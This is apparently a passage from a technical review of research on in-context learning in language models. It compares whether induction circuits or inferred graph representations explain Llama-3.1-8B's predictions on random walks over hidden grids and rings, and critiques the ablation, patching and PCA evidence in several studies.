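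A model can rely less on retrieving knowledge from its weights when a prompt contains arbitrary facts. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) distinguishes a task's schema, such as matching names with sports, from its bindings, such as Tim with tennis. The weights can store the schema, but if Tim is invented, the model can get his sport only from the prompt.

The study patches activations differently for the schema and the bindings. For the schema, it copies the output of late feed-forward layers from a prompt that matches names with foods into one that matches names with sports, and checks whether foods become more probable. For the bindings, it copies the whole residual stream from a prompt in which Tim plays basketball into one in which he plays tennis.

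The subtitle calls this a "double dissociation", which normally means that each of two functions can change without the other. The difference in method makes this harder to establish, because the residual stream already includes the output of the feed-forward layers, so the patch for bindings can carry the schema as well. The comparison would be clearer if both patches used the same components and each were checked for effects on both schema and bindings.

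Function-vector experiments are poorly suited to finding bindings because they average activations over many prompts. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and removes a fact that changes from one prompt to the next. Yin and Steinhardt included four binding tasks among their 19, but the average over all 19 doesn't show which heads those four depend on. Function-vector heads might identify the kind of answer the prompt calls for, while induction heads find the earlier mention of Tim and copy his sport. If so, removing induction heads should hurt performance more on arbitrary pairs than on antonyms, and removing function-vector heads should do the reverse.

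## Random walks on a hidden graph: one behaviour, two explanations

The structure-inference and induction accounts have met most directly on one small task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid. The top three rows were:

| apple | bird | car | egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | milk | plane | opera |
| box | sand | sun | mango |

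The grid is a graph in which each word is a node and edges join horizontal and vertical neighbours. A random walk moves from word to word along the edges and produces a prompt such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The language model, Llama-3.1-8B, is given the walk but not the grid, and predicts the next word. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours, so after "apple" it is the probability of "bird" plus that of "house". Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 19%. After about a thousand words, the model scores about 90%.

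### A grid in the activations

Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word over a recent stretch of the walk. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to these averages. Plotting the 16 averages from a late layer along the first two directions gave a recognisable, slightly distorted picture of the grid, which became clear only after hundreds of words.

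To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the average vectors h of neighbouring words:

E = Σ_ij A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so lower energy means neighbours are closer together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to reflect the graph and then uses them to predict.

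They also considered whether the model might copy neighbours from earlier in the walk. For a graph with n words, they calculated the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in l random draws, 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. With 25 words, this is 98% after 100 draws. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which did not fit this curve or a second one for copying that requires a word to have appeared twice. But both curves assume perfect copying once the word has appeared often enough. A circuit that responds more strongly as a pair of words recurs would also improve gradually. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the task, treats its reference curves more cautiously, as a sign of when copying an observed successor becomes possible.

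In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. They say the representation plays a partial causal role. An induction circuit could also produce this result, because later layers may process the changed activation as if it were the other word's and copy that word's successors.

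### Copying neighbours without a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, March 2026) proposed that the model doesn't need the grid. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so when an induction circuit copies a word that followed "apple" earlier, that word is a valid move. With enough examples, the circuit can spread probability over all the neighbours of "apple".

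Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, with one score for induction heads and another for previous-token heads, the earlier heads in the circuit. Setting the top heads' outputs to zero had these effects:

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
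| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

The random control averages results over four sets of heads, all excluding the top 32 of each kind. It shows that removing an arbitrary set of 32 heads isn't enough to cause the damage. But the random heads weren't matched to the top heads for general importance to the network, so a stricter control would use heads with equally large effects on ordinary text.

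Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy to 40% but left the grid geometry intact. The grid broke up when the top 32 previous-token heads were removed instead. A clear grid is therefore not enough for good predictions when the induction heads are missing.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads. These heads add information about the preceding word to the current position, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. The average vector for "apple" over many occurrences therefore becomes a mixture of the vectors for "apple" and its neighbours, "bird" and "house". To test the idea, Arditi gave the 16 words random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

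The reason is easiest to see on a ring, where every word has two neighbours. Suppose the words start with unrelated vectors of length 1, so the squared distance between any two is about 2. After one round of mixing, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours, 2.5 between words two steps apart and 3 between words further apart. Mixing alone has made the geometry follow the graph, so low Dirichlet energy can't show that the model searched for the graph.

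Arditi's toy model doesn't explain why the grid appears late in the prompt, since previous-token heads work from the start. The researchers average activations over a window of fixed length, so the delay isn't simply due to longer prompts giving smoother averages. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume attention patterns that generalise those of induction heads, so that each word attends only to a set of words determined by its identity. They prove that the vectors for each word then settle towards a common value, with an error bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the position in the prompt. The bound falls by a factor of 3.7 between positions 100 and 1,400. Successive layers smooth these values over the graph. Their simplified transformer takes the attention patterns as given,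 but they report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

The ablations support a large role for induction circuits, but the conference abstract for Arditi's post claims that these circuits can "fully" explain performance. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy was still about twice the chance level and kept rising as the walk got longer. Lower-ranked induction heads or a different mechanism could account for this.

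### Whether the model uses the geometry

A by-product can still affect predictions. In a replication on the same grid, Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) removed a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid picture, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace instead left accuracy at 89.7%.

That control is weak because the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length. The grid subspace contains the directions along which the words differ most. Removing it may make the words harder to tell apart, which would also hurt a copying circuit. A better control would remove other directions that separate the words equally well but do not reflect the grid.

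Ransome also combined the two kinds of ablation. Removing 32 "copy heads", which appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads, left 28% accuracy, and removing the subspace as well left 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help. This conclusion fits the induction account better than the dispute suggests. Previous-token heads write the record an induction head uses to find its match. If that record also produces the grid geometry, removing the subspace removes part of the induction head's input.

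Ransome's comparison of subspaces also fits this explanation. Different walks produced similar subspaces when the words and their places stayed the same. When the same words changed places, the subspaces were barely related, as expected if each word's vector depends on its particular neighbours.

Other experiments tested whether models could use the grid for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that several open models predicted neighbours reliably when the walk was part of their own reply. The models struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though the geometry was equally good. A simple induction head would fail here because formatting markers separate the last word of the walk from the answer, and matching a marker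 doesn't retrieve a neighbour.

The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. The models reached at most about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates. They could therefore learn the rule but mostly failed to apply it to a grid they had inferred from a walk.

This failure depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) began the prompt with complete demonstrations of a similar task, each with a different placement of words. Accuracy at moving two steps to the right improved on all five graph shapes they tested with three Qwen3 models. A probe recovered the graph about equally well with and without demonstrations, but erasing the subspace it found generally hurt performance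 more with demonstrations. They acknowledge that the control was again a random subspace.

The start and end of a two-step move never appear as consecutive words in the walk, so a language model can't solve this task by copying a successor. Success here is therefore better evidence than success at ordinary graph tracing that the model can use the structure of a graph, but it doesn't show that the model uses that structure when copying is enough.

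### Interleaving a grid and a ring

The preprint *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, May 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on prompts built from two competing graphs, a four-by-four grid and a 16-word ring. Each prompt consists of 100-token segments, and each segment comes from a walk on one of the graphs. The mixture ratio ρ is the probability that a segment comes from the ring.

The researchers fitted accuracy on each graph with the same kind of logistic curve that Bigelow and colleagues had used for personas. To the initial log-odds b they added a penalty for complexity:

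b = b₀ − λC, where C = number of edges × log₂(number of words)

The grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so their complexities are 96 and 64 bits. The fitted λ was positive, meaning the grid started with lower log-odds and needed more evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that this suggests inference about structure, because induction heads would treat both graphs alike and give a λ near zero.

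With only two graphs, λ is the difference between their initial log-odds divided by 32 bits, so it adds nothing to the observation that the grid started lower. Any other property that differs between the graphs would fit just as well. The complexity measure also does not account for how the edges are arranged. A random graph with 24 edges among 16 words would have the same complexity as the grid, 96 bits.

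Copying would also treat the graphs differently. Each word on the ring has two neighbours, while words on the grid have three on average, so an induction head can give each ring neighbour a larger share of its output. Suppose the head adds a total of 12 to the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Split evenly, that is 6 for each of two ring neighbours or 4 for each of three grid neighbours. After exponentiation, the ring neighbours together have about five times as much weight as the grid neighbours.

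The researchers also found that the model needed a longer prompt to learn the grid as the share of ring segments increased. They say induction can't explain this, but a prompt with more ring segments contains fewer grid transitions to copy. In one condition, the estimate of b₀ also stopped at the limit they set, which they acknowledge may bias λ.

### Do separate subspaces exclude induction circuits?

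Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that the grid and the ring appeared in orthogonal subspaces when the two graphs shared the same words and each supplied half the segments. They argue that an induction circuit would instead produce one blended representation.

A blend can contain two structures in separate directions. Suppose 16 words are arranged in a four-by-four grid. Each walk segment starts at a random word, and 60% of segments move only within a row while the other 40% move only within a column. If the words start with unrelated random vectors, Arditi's mixing step adds to each word's vector 60% of the average of its row-mates' vectors and 40% of the average of its column-mates'. Differences between rows then have about 4.8 times the variance of differences that depend on neither row nor column, and differences between columns have about 3.2 times. PCA would put the rows in its first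 three components and the columns in the next three, although the only operation was local averaging.

This example shows that separate subspaces don't rule out induction circuits in general. It doesn't show that mixing would separate the researchers' particular grid and ring, which depends on how the ring orders the words. Running the mixing step on the same interleaved walks would settle that. The plots they describe draw the edges of each graph over the same PCA embedding, and principal components are orthogonal by construction. The researchers list measuring the angles between the relevant subspaces as a next step.

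The energy figures give little support either. The normalised Dirichlet energy should fall as the activations align with the graph, but it rose from 0.785 in a short prompt to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. The second figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.076, so the energy may not have changed, and the result isn't evidence of better alignment. On a 16-word ring, unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07, and one round of Arditi's mixing would lower that score to 0.40.

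The interventions show that late activations affect the prediction, but not how the network computed those activations. The researchers took pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the grid run into the ring run, then compared the average logit of the grid neighbours with that of the ring neighbours. The patch restored 60% of the difference at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the patch at layer 30 may only transfer a nearly finished prediction, as the late-layer patches could in the coin-toss experiments.

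The patch also favoured grid neighbours whose edges were absent from the ring prompt. On these "held-out" edges the contrast was negative at layer 16 but reached 0.49 at layer 26 and 2.00 at layer 30. However, only the ring prompt, which received the activation, lacked these edges. The grid prompt that supplied it was 1,400 tokens long, enough to cross each edge about 58 times on average. An induction circuit could have copied those transitions in the grid run, and the patch would then have transferred the result to the ring run. A test for inference beyond copying would need edges absent from both prompts.

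To steer the model, the researchers added the average difference between grid and ring activations to its activations on new ring prompts. At five times its natural size, this vector recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the graphs, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same size and −0.006 for one calculated from shuffled labels. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction. But at its natural size the vector recovered only 0.087, and it had much less effect on individual held-out edges.

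Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction circuits and representations of the hidden structure operate together. They may be right, but they didn't remove any attention heads, so their experiments can't show how much each contributes. Arditi's ablations show that copying circuits matter a great deal on this task, and nothing in the preprint requires a second mechanism.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

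Copying can be Bayesian, as with the Markov chains, if the prior treats each word's successors as unrelated to any other word's. The dispute is better understood as being about whether Llama's predictions follow such a prior or one that expects regular graphs, and which components produce those predictions.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. On a six-by-six grid, the model's predictions for a five-word walk hardly changed when the same walk had appeared once early in the prompt. They take this as evidence against reliance on copying alone. But a walk of about 1,000 words crosses each edge about eight times in each direction, so one more example should make little difference to a circuit that copies single steps.

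Their second test represented each node with four words of similar meaning. The prompt left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring nodes, and the model still predicted them. Literal copying can't explain this, but an induction head that matches similar words could, by treating "cat" like "dog" and copying what had followed "dog". Olsson and colleagues report such heads in large models, so to rule them out the test needs words unrelated in meaning.

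A first check could use existing runs. Suppose the walk has left "apple" ten times, seven times for "bird" and three for "house". A predictor based on the rule that the walk chooses evenly among neighbours should give each word 50%, while one that copies in proportion to the counts should give "bird" about 70% and "house" about 30%. The usual accuracy measure doesn't show this difference because it adds the two probabilities together.

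A stronger experiment would test a neighbour that the walk has not yet revealed. Suppose a short walk has crossed the edges apple–bird, bird–milk, milk–house, bird–car and car–egg, but has never moved between "apple" and "house". Along the observed edges, "house" and "egg" are both three steps from "apple". A copying circuit should not favour either word after "apple", and neighbour mixing should bring both about equally close to it. A model that had inferred a grid should give "house" a higher probability, because that edge completes a square. The walk has to be short because, over a long walk, never crossing an edge is evidence that the edge does not exist. If "house" is one of two neighbours of "apple", the chance of leaving "apple" ten times without going to "house" is less than one in a thousand.

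Researchers would need to repeat this with many placements of the words, keeping the two candidates equally frequent and equally recent. They could then ablate the top induction heads. Under the dual-mechanism account, the preference for "house" should survive the ablation while accuracy on observed edges falls. If the preference also disappears, the inference depends on the copying circuit. If the model showed no preference before the ablation, copying would be enough to explain the task, though a Bayesian learner whose prior gives grids little weight would make the same predictions.
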